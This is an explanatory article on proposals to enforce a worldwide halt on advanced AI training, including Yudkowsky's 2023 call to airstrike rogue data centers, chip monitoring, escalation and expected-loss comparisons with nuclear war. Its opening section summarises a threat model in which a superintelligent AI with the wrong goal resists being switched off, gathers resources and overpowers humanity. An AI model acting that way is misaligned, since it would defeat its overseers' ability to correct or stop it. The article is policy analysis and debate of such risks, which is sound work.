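# Military Force Against Unauthorized AI Data Centers: The Proposal and the Escalation Debate

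## Why data centers would be the target of an enforced halt

An enforced halt on advanced AI would be a worldwide ban on training more capable general AI systems, with no fixed end date, that governments would enforce against anyone who tried to break it. In March 2023, Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), wrote in TIME that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data center by airstrike, a last resort that is the most disputed part of the idea. A data center is a building full of networked computers, and those relevant to this debate hold enough specialized chips to train or run advanced AI. A rogue data center is one that trains AI in breach of the halt, whether or not its host state agreed to the halt.

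The call for an enforced halt comes from a fear of superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. MIRI's *The Problem* argues that developers cannot tell what an AI system would pursue once it was powerful, because they do not write its goals themselves. An automated process adjusts billions of numbers until the system's behavior scores well, and nobody can read the system's goals from those numbers. The paper also argues that an AI good at long, difficult projects will pursue something tenaciously, and that almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and with no humans able to switch the AI off. A superintelligence with the wrong goal would therefore compete with humanity and win, and its makers would get no second attempt. On this view, the danger is the same whoever builds it, so a ban in only the United States and a few allied countries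 would not be enough. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, estimate that a pause by the United States alone might provide six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up, and that a pause by only the United States and China might provide a couple of years.

MIRI's research leaders put the chance of extinction above 90 percent if governments do not step in soon. Most of the field is much less sure. Scher and colleagues, of MIRI's policy team, cite a 2023 survey of researchers at leading AI conferences in which 38 percent gave at least a 10 percent chance to an outcome as bad as extinction if AI comes to outperform humans at every task. Scher and colleagues argue that even 10 percent would be far too high, because the nuclear industry takes strict precautions against risks hundreds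 of times less likely. That comparison supports strict rules, but it does not show that enforcing them would be worth a war.

### What a training run needs

Hardware is a better target for enforcement than software, because anyone can copy software in seconds, while training an AI model requires hardware that can do a vast amount of arithmetic. Engineers measure the size of a training run, the long computation that produces a model, by its total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP (floating-point operations). DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP by the figures that Scher and colleagues use. MIRI's *Summary* of the same proposal puts the number of models above 10^25 FLOP at about 30 as of 2025, the first of them OpenAI's GPT-4.

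AI chips, mostly graphics processors (GPUs), do this arithmetic. The usual yardstick is the H100, a chip from the American company Nvidia. *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware and models, defines one "H100-equivalent" as the peak performance of a single H100, roughly 2 × 10^15 low-precision operations per second. Developers use many chips at once because a few would take too long. Running at half its peak speed, one H100 would need about 320 years to complete 10^25 operations. At the same speed, sixteen of them, about what a well-funded university lab has, would need 20 years, and a hundred thousand would need a little over a day. Real runs are slower because the chips must keep exchanging results, which is also why developers put them close together with fast links between them. Epoch AI counts several buildings as one data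 center if they share an owner or operator and are near each other, as a rule of thumb less than 10 km apart.

Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, give four reasons why chips are a practical point of control for governments: advanced training needs many of them, large numbers are detectable, inspectors can count them, and few companies can make them. Nvidia designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC fabricates them, and only ASML of the Netherlands makes the machines that TSMC uses. China is building its own supply around Huawei, but Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, estimate that Huawei produces about 4% as much computing capacity as Nvidia. Barnett and Scher do not expect chips to remain a practical point of control forever, because more countries may learn to make them, developers may learn to spread training over distant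 sites, and better algorithms may reduce the number of chips that a dangerous training run requires.

A training run produces a file. Once the run has finished and someone has copied the file elsewhere, destroying the data center removes the chips but not the AI. For a related reason, Scher and colleagues insist that a halt has to come before anyone trains a dangerous system, because governments would afterwards have to control every computer able to run it as well as those able to train it.

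### The largest sites in 2026

The biggest AI data centers use as much electricity as small cities, and Epoch AI's *AI data centers* describes them going from empty land to operation in under two years. Epoch AI found in June 2026 that the record for computing capacity at a single site had doubled every seven months since August 2024. Colossus 2 in Tennessee held the record in November 2026. Its chips belong to SpaceXAI, the AI arm of Elon Musk's SpaceX. One of the largest sites in China is Huawei's campus at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. The figures below are estimates from Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) and *Huawei Horinger* (2026).

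| | Colossus 2 | Huawei Horinger |
|---|---|---|
| Computing capacity (H100-equivalents) | 1,112,000 | 81,000 |
| Power for the computing hardware | 946 MW | 170 MW |
| Capital cost | $35.8 billion | $6.4 billion |
| Start of land clearing | February 2025 | October 2023 |
| Projected capacity | 1,824,000 in early 2027 | 141,000 in early 2028 |

Horinger thus has about 7 percent of the computing capacity of Colossus 2 but draws 18 percent as much power, because Huawei's chips do less work per watt. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranks Colossus 2 second, behind a campus that Amazon runs for the AI company Anthropic at New Carlisle, at 1,037 MW. For comparison, the city of San Diego uses about 800 MW on average.

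Data centers of this size are hard to hide, and outsiders can learn a lot about them from commercial satellite images. Chips turn nearly all their electricity into heat, which the building has to shed. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) used the cooling equipment at Horinger to estimate the power of the computers inside. They identified the cooling units by type and size, counted them, and calculated how much heat they could remove. The buildings in one of the campus's three zones looked almost identical to the rest but had far fewer cooling towers, so Cottier and Bye concluded that they probably held no powerful AI chips. In one image, colored ghosting around the fan blades showed that the fans were turning.

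The method has limits. Cottier and Bye give a 90 percent confidence interval for Horinger of 36,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's database covered an estimated 44 percent of the world's AI computing capacity in September 2026, and sites under 100 MW are harder to find. Intelligence agencies can do better than a research group using satellite pictures, but counting cooling towers doesn't reveal what the chips are computing. A data center can train a new model in one hall while running an old one for customers in the next, and Colossus 2 serves Anthropic and the coding company Cursor as well as its owner. A strike on such a site would cut off lawful users along with any forbidden training run.

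Not all the large sites are in the two countries that would have to lead a halt. Epoch AI projected in June 2026 that a data center for OpenAI in the United Arab Emirates would reach about 250,000 H100-equivalents by December and 2 million by the start of 2028, more than Colossus 2 has now.

### The steps before an airstrike

Proponents of a halt picture a coalition of the states that have agreed to it, led by the United States and China. If the coalition suspected a breach, its options would be, roughly from least to most severe, monitoring, inspection, diplomacy, export controls, sanctions, cyber sabotage and an airstrike.

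To locate the chips, Scher and colleagues would combine sales records, mandatory reporting, electricity use, satellite pictures, whistleblowers and espionage. Inspections would then show what the chips are being used for. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* describes inspectors who work on site beside the staff, question them about their projects and examine the equipment by hand, as inspectors already do at nuclear power plants and banks. Both monitoring and inspection work well among states that have joined the agreement. A non-party, a state that has stayed out or left, can refuse to admit inspectors, and the coalition would then have to rely on what it could see from outside.

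The next step is diplomacy, from which proponents expect a great deal. According to *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, a page on the website for Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a government that understood the danger would not want to build superintelligence, because its own people would die too. But governments may continue to disagree about the danger, as researchers do. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that a leader might remain unpersuaded, and expect a coalition of great powers to change that leader's incentives.

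Export controls deny a state new chips and the machines for making them. The United States already applies them to China for reasons unrelated to a halt, and Scher and colleagues would apply them to non-parties from the start, before any dispute over a particular site. These controls don't affect chips that a country already has. Sanctions affect more of its economy through trade limits, asset freezes and visa bans. Cyber sabotage is the first step that does damage, since an intrusion might corrupt the training run or shut down the cooling. Sabotage may leave the building standing and the attacker unidentified, whereas an airstrike would destroy the building and reveal who attacked it. The draft treaty that MIRI summarizes reserves both kinds of attack for emergencies or cases where everything else has failed.

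This order works only if there is time to go through it. Sanctions and export controls take years to have an effect, but a country that already had a hundred thousand chips could repeat a run of GPT-4's size within days. Nobody knows how large a run would produce superintelligence, but the breakout time (the interval between deciding to break a halt and completing the forbidden AI) could be too short for anything but the last two steps, as Scher and colleagues concede. If the coalition scrapped the world's AI chips and the factories that make them, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild. Scher and colleagues would still rather keep the chips under inspection so that people can still use existing AI, and they rely on strong verification and political will to make up for the shorter warning.

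### Deterrence, escalation and two kinds of first strike

The coalition would much prefer never to carry out the last step. Deterrence means preventing an act by threatening a response that would make it not worth doing. In this case, a government would leave its chips idle because it expects to be bombed if it starts the run. The government has to know about the threat and believe it, so Yudkowsky and Soares want the coalition to announce clearly, in advance, what it would treat as an attack on its own survival. They point to North Korea, which built nuclear weapons in defiance of international law but has not used them, because its leaders know that nobody wins a nuclear war. The parallel is imperfect because North Korea's leaders do not doubt what a nuclear weapon would do to them, while a government that starts a forbidden training run probably doubts that the result would kill anyone.

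A conflict escalates when it becomes more violent or draws in more participants, and it can escalate as far as nuclear war. For example, a state whose data center is destroyed might fire missiles at an air base, and its ally might join in. Yudkowsky and Soares openly accept this danger. They write that if any cause could justify limited military action, or even a war that the other side chose to widen, "saving the human race ought to qualify."

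Strategists and lawyers distinguish between pre-emptive and preventive force. Pre-emptive force is used against an attack that is about to happen, such as bombing missiles while their crews prepare to launch them. Preventive force is used against a danger that may arise later, such as the American strike on Iran in June 2025, which aimed to disrupt the country's ability to make nuclear weapons. People who write about AI do not always keep to this distinction. MIRI, for instance, expects that states which grasp the danger may "act preemptively" against anyone trying to build superintelligence. Most such strikes would be preventive by these definitions, since a half-finished training run is not an attack and its owners may not intend one. A proponent can answer that the danger arises when the run is completed, that this may be days away, and that no one will be able to respond afterwards. The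 legal analysis will depend a good deal on how near the danger has to be and how sure of it a government has to be.

Four questions remain unanswered. Could preventing human extinction justify risking nuclear war? Would international law allow one state to bomb a data center in another? Would threats of force sustain a halt, or lead governments to bury their chips and arm themselves against the coalition? Did the talk of airstrikes help or hurt the people trying to bring about a halt?

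## The 2023 TIME article and its author's clarifications

Yudkowsky wrote his article in reply to a milder proposal, the Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, which appeared on March 29, 2023. Its signatories asked every AI lab to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, and governments to impose a moratorium if the labs did not act quickly. Fortune (2023) counted more than 1,100 signatories, including Elon Musk and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, and pointed out that they had not explained how anyone would verify a pause.

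Yudkowsky responded in TIME the same day. He respected the signatories and said a six-month pause would be better than nothing, but he had not signed the letter because he thought it understated the danger and asked for too little. He wrote that it had taken more than 60 years to get from the first ideas about AI to the systems of 2023, and that making a superhuman AI safe, even just in the sense that it would not kill everyone, could reasonably take at least half as long. He warned that a lab might meanwhile cross a critical threshold without noticing.

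He saw no sign that the labs were prepared for this. OpenAI intended to have a future AI work out how to align AI, that is, how to make it pursue what its makers intend, and he wrote that DeepMind had no plan at all. By his account, many researchers privately expected a catastrophe but kept working because they assumed that others would carry on without them. If so, no single lab can solve the problem by stopping, which is why he appealed to all governments at once.

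### The demands

He then set out what governments would have to do, in this order:

1. Make the moratorium on new large training runs indefinite and worldwide, with no exceptions for governments or militaries.
2. Shut down all large GPU clusters and all large training runs.
3. Cap the computing power that anyone may use to train an AI system, and lower the cap over the years as training methods become more efficient.
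4. Conclude multinational agreements at once, so that forbidden work does not simply move abroad.
5. Keep track of every GPU sold.
6. Be ready to use force against a country outside the agreement that builds a GPU cluster.
7. Stop treating AI as a contest between nations, and state openly how much risk the allied nuclear powers will accept in order to prevent large training runs.

The only exception he considered was for AI that works solely on biology, is not trained on text from the internet, and does not reach the point of talking or planning, and he would have dropped it immediately if it complicated matters. He also thought that if the United States moved first, China would need to see that it was not seeking an advantage. Most of these measures are regulation, but they are severe, since closing every large cluster would also end much of the ordinary use of existing AI.

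The dispute was about the last two demands, which concerned force and diplomacy. Yudkowsky wrote in TIME that governments should be "less scared of a shooting conflict between nations" than of a breach of the moratorium, and should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike." He also wanted them to say openly that stopping AI from causing extinction is "a priority above preventing a full nuclear exchange." He wrote that the allied nuclear countries should be "willing to run some risk of nuclear exchange" to make large training runs less likely.

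The sentence about the airstrike concerns a country outside the agreement. Yudkowsky did not discuss what should happen to a member that cheats, which is the usual problem in enforcing a treaty. Building the cluster would be grounds for force, months before any dangerous training run could finish, and the evidence would come from intelligence agencies. He did not estimate how likely nuclear war would be after such a strike, so a reader who agrees that extinction is worse than nuclear war may still not know whether to support the policy.

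### First reactions

Reporters led with different parts of the article. Business Insider led with Yudkowsky's call to "shut it all down." DatacenterDynamics, a trade publication, opened with his proposals to cap computing power and track GPUs, and his belief that "we should be prepared to blow up rogue data centers." VICE ran the most hostile headline, *AI Theorist Says Nuclear War Preferable to Developing Advanced AI*, and its writer said Yudkowsky wanted the world to "threaten to nuke countries that won't stop researching the new technology."

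No such threat appears in the article. But the VICE writer also argued, independently of this misreading, that if either the United States or China bombed a data center in the other country, the result would be war, "full stop." The Pentagon had recently shot down a Chinese balloon, and the writer could not imagine it responding to an airstrike on San Antonio with less than its full force. The writer also contrasted nuclear weapons, whose effects people have seen and studied, with a superintelligence that may never exist.

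The article came up at the White House within a day, at the March 30 press briefing. Peter Doocy of Fox News first asked about the open letter, then quoted Yudkowsky's prediction that "literally everyone on Earth will die" and asked the press secretary, Karine Jean-Pierre, whether she agreed that this did not sound good. The White House transcript, *Press Briefing by Press Secretary Karine Jean-Pierre* (2023), records laughter after the question. "It sounds crazy," Doocy went on. "But is it?" Jean-Pierre replied that a "comprehensive process" was under way and referred him to the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a set of principles that the administration had published the previous October. Doocy had not mentioned airstrikes, so her answers are not evidence of what the administration thought of them. According to Fox News' *White House responds to concerns about AI development*, she referred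 further questions to the National Security Council, which had not commented more than 24 hours later.

Mike Solana, who writes the technology newsletter Pirate Wires, attacked the article as a move toward violence. *Bomb the Data Centers (Smart People Agree)*, which he published on April 4, argued that the deaths from AI were speculation, while Yudkowsky had actually proposed the bombing. Solana also argued that a person who truly believed the engineers down the street were about to kill everyone would try to stop them by force, so Yudkowsky, who went on podcasts instead, probably did not believe it. Solana added that someone less stable might, and ended with the warning "You're going to get someone killed."

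Solana also wrote that he would reconsider if anyone showed him real evidence of an approaching apocalypse, and might then say "okay, maybe bomb the nerds." So his disagreement with Yudkowsky was fundamentally about how good the evidence was. His fear for the engineers' safety would be reasonable even if Yudkowsky were right about AI.

People who already took the danger seriously were also divided. Late on March 29, jacquesthibs (2023), in *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down*, posted extracts on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for a movement that tries to find ways to do the most good. David Mathers objected that a prominent member of the community was asking governments to commit in advance to military strikes, even against nuclear powers. A supporter answered that the policy made sense and that "international treaties with teeth" were plausibly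 necessary. A reply to the supporter said that Yudkowsky would attack countries "whether or not they sign up to the treaty," which is not treaty enforcement.

Another supporter compared the plan with the Biological Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans germ weapons. This commenter suggested that if a country stayed out of the treaty and openly made such weapons, the members would respond, perhaps with force. They might, but the convention gives them no right to attack a non-member, and the comparison depends on a guess about what they would do. The same commenter expected smaller countries to give in to diplomacy or sanctions long before any bombing. That is plausible for a small country that needs to trade with the coalition, but much less so for Russia, which Yudkowsky soon used as his example.

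Commenters also disagreed about what "rogue" meant. In the thread that jacquesthibs started, Greg Colbourn took it to mean a reckless private group, or even a terrorist cell, whose own government would usually shut it down. Jason replied that bombing such a group would still violate some country's territory unless the group was on a ship in international waters. Jason also doubted that anyone could gather the necessary money and people without the host government's consent. The article supports Jason's reading, since its sentence about force refers to "a country outside the agreement."

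### Whose nuclear weapons

Yudkowsky replied on Twitter on March 30 and 31, and his replies appear as addenda in reposted versions of the TIME article. On March 31 he rejected the claim that he had proposed nuclear strikes. He meant that the coalition should be willing to destroy a data center that might kill everyone, even if its host state had nuclear weapons and threatened to use them. The risk of a nuclear exchange therefore came from possible retaliation by that state. He still supported the taboo against using nuclear weapons first, and saw no reason to use them on a data center when conventional weapons would do. He added that if he had meant to propose nuclear strikes, he would have said so very clearly, because vagueness on that subject is dangerous.

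The article's wording supports Yudkowsky. People do not normally use "airstrike" to mean a nuclear attack, and running a risk of nuclear war is different from starting one, which refutes the VICE writer's claim about threatening to nuke countries. But Yudkowsky overstated his case when he maintained that the right reading was obvious to anyone who came to the article fresh. On jacquesthibs's forum thread, Daniel Eth, a careful commenter who was defending the proposal, made much the same mistake as the hostile readers. He thought it plausible that enforcement could go as far as nuclear weapons, perhaps against hardened data centers. Rob Bensinger disputed this, and Eth withdrew it after Yudkowsky's clarification.

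Émile Torres, a former supporter of the movement and now one of its harshest critics, accepted the correction but thought it made little difference. In Truthdig's *‘Before It’s Too Late, Buddy’*, Torres noted that Yudkowsky meant only conventional first strikes and asked "what does this matter if the result is a nuclear war." The distinction affects the odds of nuclear war, since a government that has lost one building to conventional bombs has more ways to respond than a government under nuclear attack. It also leaves the decision to use nuclear weapons with the other side. But it would not help the people killed if that side used them, and it does not weaken the VICE writer's prediction of a wider war.

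Torres also recorded an exchange from April 1, when someone asked Yudkowsky how many people could die to prevent AGI. Yudkowsky answered that enough survivors had to remain "to form a viable reproductive population, with room to spare," along with a sustainable food supply. Torres read this as permitting more than eight billion deaths. Yudkowsky was describing the most people humanity could lose and still recover, not predicting how many deaths a strike would cause. Still, his answer leaves little doubt that he meant the ranking in the article literally.

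### Lawful force and violence

In an addendum on March 30, Yudkowsky replied to people who had called the article an incitement to violence. He distinguished lawful from unlawful force and argued that in ordinary speech "violence" often refers only to the unlawful kind. People who say they oppose violence do not usually mean that nobody may punch a mugger, or that the state may not collect taxes. His own example was NIMBY ("not in my back yard") planning rules, which he thinks are wrong. He accepts that the law ultimately has force behind it, but he would still condemn anyone who shot a city councilor for enforcing those rules, and he would call it a misuse of language if the killer complained that the councilor had been violent.

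He did not claim that lawful force is always right or that unlawful force is always wrong. He conceded that one could make a case for John Brown, the American abolitionist who took up arms against slavery. He also worried that calling a treaty violence might encourage actual terrorism, presumably because people who want the treaty and see no difference between it and terrorism have one less reason to reject terrorism.

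This is a good answer to one accusation. The TIME article does not call for private individuals to attack anyone, and a government's threat to bomb a site under a published agreement differs from a letter bomb in who decides, who is accountable and who can call it off. The same answer partly addresses Solana's point about sincerity, since a person can believe that AI will kill everyone and still refuse to attack engineers, either because private killing is wrong or because it would not stop the training runs.

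Torres found a remark that fits the distinction less well. Asked whether he would have supported bombing the Wuhan laboratory that was studying pathogens in 2019, Yudkowsky put the chance that it had caused the pandemic at roughly 50 percent and wrote that if he could bomb it in secret he probably would, "and then throw up a lot." The question was a hypothetical about a time machine, and he added that he could think of better uses for one. But a secret bombing by one man is plainly unlawful force. The remark is consistent with the addendum, where he had already allowed that unlawful force might sometimes be right, but it shows that he does not treat the line between lawful and unlawful force as absolute. A reader who shares his view of AI might ask why that line should hold for AI.

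The larger weakness is that Yudkowsky's example comes from inside a single country. A city councilor has authority over all the city's residents, including those who voted for somebody else, but a treaty normally gets its authority from the states that sign it. If a member had agreed in advance that the others could bomb a forbidden site, the strike would somewhat resemble police work. A country that never signed has not given that permission, so the coalition would need some other legal ground for its strike, and Yudkowsky did not name one.

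### Honesty about force, and warning in advance

Many treaty proposals don't say what will happen to those who refuse. In the same addendum, Yudkowsky explained why he had mentioned airstrikes, citing George Orwell and Robert Heinlein. Orwell objected to euphemisms that hide deaths and so win support for brutal policies without anyone having to justify those deaths. Heinlein thought it beneath a citizen to feel morally superior to the police and soldiers who defend the law on that citizen's behalf. Yudkowsky wrote that an effective treaty may mean sanctions that starve families or a war that kills people outright. He said he had been frank partly so that honest opponents could argue that the treaty was not worth it.

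Several of Yudkowsky's defenders on the forum stressed that the coalition would probably never have to carry out the threat. Yudkowsky himself thought that threatening such things and not having to do them was "not very morally distinct" from doing them, though he conceded that Orwell, who cared more about how many people were actually killed, had a point. If Yudkowsky is right, the hope that no strike will ever happen does little to excuse the threat, and supporters have to defend the strike itself.

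The argument from honesty has limits, because a proposal for a treaty is not always a proposal for force. Many trade and climate agreements work without threats of force because their members value good relations and expect the others to reciprocate. Yudkowsky's treaty is different because he believes that a single violation could be fatal. The article acknowledges the risk of escalation but does not estimate it, so readers who accept his invitation to debate that risk have to supply their own probabilities.

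Yudkowsky's other reason for being explicit was strategic. In his March 31 addendum to the TIME article, he asked readers to suppose that Britain, the United States and China believed large training runs might kill everyone, and that Russia was building a large GPU cluster. Russia threatens to answer any attack with nuclear weapons and expects the others to back down. They believe they will die if they do nothing, so they attack, and Russia has to carry out its threat or abandon it. Neither side wanted this outcome, which came about because Russia misjudged what the others would do. If they had announced their intentions well in advance, Russia could have stopped building. Yudkowsky pointed out that this holds even if the cluster was harmless, because the outcome depends on what the other three believe and how they will act on it.

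This reasoning about threats seems right. He supported it by claiming that both world wars began because governments had not made clear what would make them fight, but the history is more complicated. A warning prevents a war only if the other side believes it and prefers to give way. Germany invaded Poland in September 1939 even though Britain had publicly guaranteed Poland's independence that March.

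The threat also has to specify what the other side must avoid, and Yudkowsky described the forbidden act in three different ways. In the article it was building a GPU cluster outside the agreement. On March 31 it was building a data center "that might kill everyone on Earth." In his TED talk later in 2023, according to *A transcription of the TED talk by Eliezer Yudkowsky*, the target was "an unmonitored datacenter in a non-signatory country." A government that refused to sign but let inspectors into its data centers would be safe under the wording of the talk but might be bombed under that of the article. This inconsistency is forgivable in an opinion piece and a six-minute talk, but a coalition that wanted to avoid a war by miscalculation would have to settle on one rule.

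### States that never agreed

Yudkowsky did not dispute that most international agreements bind only the states that sign them. He wrote that it would be "extraordinary" for an alliance to declare its intention to strike a country outside it, though he cited Israel's 1981 attack on Iraq's Osirak reactor as a precedent. He kept the idea because a plan that relied on every country joining voluntarily would fail if even one refused. The critic on the forum had therefore understood him correctly when objecting that this was not treaty enforcement.

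Yudkowsky also did not expect anyone to adopt the proposal. "I expect that we all die," he wrote on March 31, after explaining that he had spent twenty years looking for other options. He repeated this at TED, where he called the coalition his "best bad take" and admitted he had no realistic plan. The VICE writer had called it "asinine" to think that one nuclear superpower could persuade another to stop working on AI, and Yudkowsky was hardly more hopeful. He was describing what survival would require in case, as he put it, many people woke up one day and decided they did not want to die.

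That changes how to read the proposal, but it does not answer the objections to it. A government could adopt the airstrikes and leave out the rest, including the effort to persuade China that the Americans want no advantage. The VICE writer feared a war between the United States and China, which Yudkowsky's example avoids by putting both countries in the coalition. On the forum, a commenter named justsaying, who was frightened of AGI and supported treaties, called bombing data centers in another nuclear power "insane" under almost any circumstances. Yudkowsky's clarifications could not have satisfied this commenter, because Yudkowsky had just confirmed that he did mean such strikes.

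The best argument for enforcing the treaty against countries that have not signed it is that they would be risking other people's lives as well as their own. People in Brazil or Kenya have not agreed to let another country build something that might kill them, and that country's refusal to sign does not change that. This argument works well when everyone can see the danger, as they could with a leaking reactor near a border. But the danger from AI is disputed, and the countries that decided the question would also send the bombers. Yudkowsky wrote only that force should follow "if intelligence says" that a cluster is being built, without explaining how certain the intelligence would have to be or who would check it. In his example, Russia would lose its data center because other governments believed in a danger that it did not, and he proposed no court or panel where it could challenge them.

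## Whether preventing extinction justifies a risk of nuclear war

Even if extinction is worse than nuclear war, as Yudkowsky held, a government that bombs a data center is choosing between two sets of chances, and the worse outcome may also be the less likely one. The case for a strike needs five premises:

1. Human extinction would be much worse than even a very large nuclear war.
2. The AI project has a substantial chance of causing extinction.
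3. Destroying the data center has a good chance of preventing that.
4. The strike has only a small chance of starting a nuclear war.
5. Governments may do whatever has the lowest expected loss, even if it kills people who have done nothing wrong.

Anyone who rejects one of these has a reason to reject the strike, and different critics have rejected different ones.

### Parfit's comparison

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit compared three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 percent of the world's people, and one that kills everyone. He believed that the difference between the two wars was "very much greater" than the difference between peace and the first war, though he thought most people believe the opposite. Civilization began only a few thousand years ago, and the Earth will remain habitable for at least another billion years. The survivors of the first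 war could have descendants for all that time, but the second war would end human history near its beginning. Matthew Rendall, of the University of Nottingham, quotes an estimate that the second war would be "something like a million times worse."

Parfit pointed out that people who care little about the total amount of happiness could still share this view because they value science, art and progress toward a just world, and the greatest achievements in these areas probably lie in the future.

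Not everyone agrees that the loss of humanity's future makes extinction so bad. *Can We Explain the Extinction Intuition* (Roberts 2025) describes the opposite extreme, antinatalism, which holds that it would be better for humanity to die out even if all future people would be happy and harm nobody. A more common reply to Parfit is that people who never exist miss nothing, so extinction is bad mainly for the people alive when it happens. On that view, a war that kills 99 percent of people is almost as bad as one that kills everyone.

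Concern for future generations can count for or against a strike. During the Cold War, some people argued for or against nuclear deterrence by asking whether it was better to be "red or dead." Jeff McMahan (1986) objected that this question ignored people in other countries, including those with no part in the conflict, and perhaps most importantly the effects of nuclear war on future generations. Concern for future generations was therefore a further reason to fear nuclear war, and it is a reason to risk one only if another threat is more likely to cause human extinction.

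### How many people a nuclear war would kill

The highest death estimates come from models of famine. Burning cities would send soot into the upper atmosphere, where it could block sunlight for years and ruin harvests worldwide, an effect known as nuclear winter. *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins, 2025) cites a 2022 estimate by Xia and colleagues that a war between India and Pakistan could kill more than 2 billion people, and one between the United States and Russia more than 5 billion. Five billion is about 60 percent of the people now alive. Xia and colleagues used the smaller population of 2010, so their own figure is closer to 80 percent.

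These deaths are not inevitable, even after such a war. In *Nuclear war, nuclear winter and the food system*, an overview for a United Nations panel, Jehn (2026) notes that Xia and colleagues assumed food trade would stop completely and people would adapt only a little. Other researchers assumed continued trade and a rapid switch to hardier crops, seaweed and other foods, and found that this could prevent many and perhaps all of the famine deaths. But Jehn also cites work predicting severe trade disruption after even a small nuclear war, and says nobody has clear ideas about how to keep countries trading.

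Scientists disagree even more about the soot. According to Jehn, estimates of how much would burn in a modern city range so widely that some imply nuclear winter is impossible and others that it is guaranteed. Ross (2025) shows in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* that scientists at universities and civilian agencies tend to predict severe cooling, while those at the laboratories that design American nuclear weapons tend to doubt it. Ross suspects that the laboratories' interests affect their scientists' judgment, but grants that many of the uncertainties these scientists point to are real. Jehn adds that outsiders cannot easily check the weapons laboratories' calculations, and that critics have called the civilian group's assumptions too pessimistic.

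The US Congress asked for an independent review of this research. The resulting report, the National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), gives no death toll because uncertainty accumulates at every step from the first explosion to the failed harvest. It recommends that future models include wars ranging from a single detonation to 2,000 warheads, and judges that a country at war would be more likely to use about half its arsenal than all of it. *Impacts of Nuclear War on Human Health from Changed Surface Ultraviolet Radiation* (Xu, Xia and colleagues, 2026) estimates that ozone damage from a war between India and Pakistan could cause up to 75,000 extra deaths from skin cancer over a century, far fewer than the famine would cause.

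Few researchers expect a nuclear war to kill everyone. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins conclude that it is unlikely to cause extinction directly but would severely weaken humanity's ability to deal with other threats. For someone who shares Parfit's view, a nuclear war would therefore be bad mainly because civilization might never recover.

### The trade in numbers

Set the badness of extinction at 1. Let p be the chance that the project would cause extinction, s the chance that a strike would avert it, q the chance that the strike would lead to nuclear war, and w the badness of that war as a share of extinction. Without a strike, the expected loss is p. With a strike, it is the remaining risk from AI, p(1 − s), plus the new risk from nuclear war, q·w. The strike has the lower expected loss if p(1 − s) + q·w < p, which simplifies to:

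p·s > q·w

Three invented cases show how much depends on the inputs.

| | p | s | q | w | p·s | q·w | Does the strike pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near-certain danger | 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.475 | 0.06 | Yes |
| Uncertain danger | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.03 | 0.12 | No |
| Uncertain danger, low w | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.01 | Yes |

In the first case, the strike would be justified unless the chance of nuclear war were above 79 percent. In the second, it would be justified only if that chance were below 5 percent. The third case differs from the second only in w, but that difference reverses the conclusion.

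An analyst might set w at 0.05 for either of two reasons. The first is expecting a smaller war or a milder famine, which would kill about 400 million people. The second is sharing Parfit's view and thinking that a war which killed 5 billion would still leave humanity a 95 percent chance of recovering. In the second case, the strike nearly doubles the danger to everyone now living, for the sake of people who do not yet exist. With the numbers in the table, a person alive today has a 10 percent chance of dying if there is no strike. If there is one, that person has a 7 percent chance of dying from AI and about a 12 percent chance of dying in the war or the famine. A government would find this hard to explain to voters in its own country or any other.

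A single value of w also ignores how widely nuclear wars could vary in severity. Suppose that a strike carries a 20 percent chance of some use of nuclear weapons, but that three times out of four the fighting stops after a few explosions and 80 million deaths, or 1 percent of humanity. The expected loss from nuclear war is then 0.05 × 0.6 + 0.15 × 0.01, or about 0.03, which is a quarter of the figure in the second case and nearly equal to the benefit of the strike. The decision would depend on whether leaders could stop a nuclear war once it had started, which nobody knows.

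### What p refers to

Published estimates of the danger from AI vary widely. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) lists 99.99 percent from the AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy, about 20 percent from Elon Musk, 10 to 25 percent from Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, and 10 to 20 percent from Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks. Hinton said that anyone who gives such a number is "just making a wild guess." Yann LeCun, another pioneer, thinks AI doom is "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust."

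Typical researchers give lower estimates in surveys. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ* about its 2023 survey, the median answer was 5 percent on most versions of the question and 10 percent on one. The similar answers across different wordings suggest that researchers hold these opinions consistently, though this doesn't show that the opinions are correct.

If s is 0.3 and w is 0.6, the median researcher's estimate of 5 percent would justify a strike only if the chance of nuclear war were below 2.5 percent. Musk's estimate of 20 percent would raise that limit to 10 percent, and a p of 95 percent would raise it to nearly 48 percent. So someone who takes the risk from AI very seriously by ordinary standards could still oppose bombing a nuclear power.

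The p in the formula is the risk from one project in one country, whereas these estimates cover everything that anyone might do with AI, and some include disasters short of extinction, such as a permanent loss of human control. If the total risk were 95 percent and spread evenly over a hundred large training runs, each run would carry a risk of about 3 percent. In the first case, p·s would then fall to 0.015, well below the 0.06 on the other side. Even a person who is nearly certain that AI will kill everyone might therefore have to oppose the strike.

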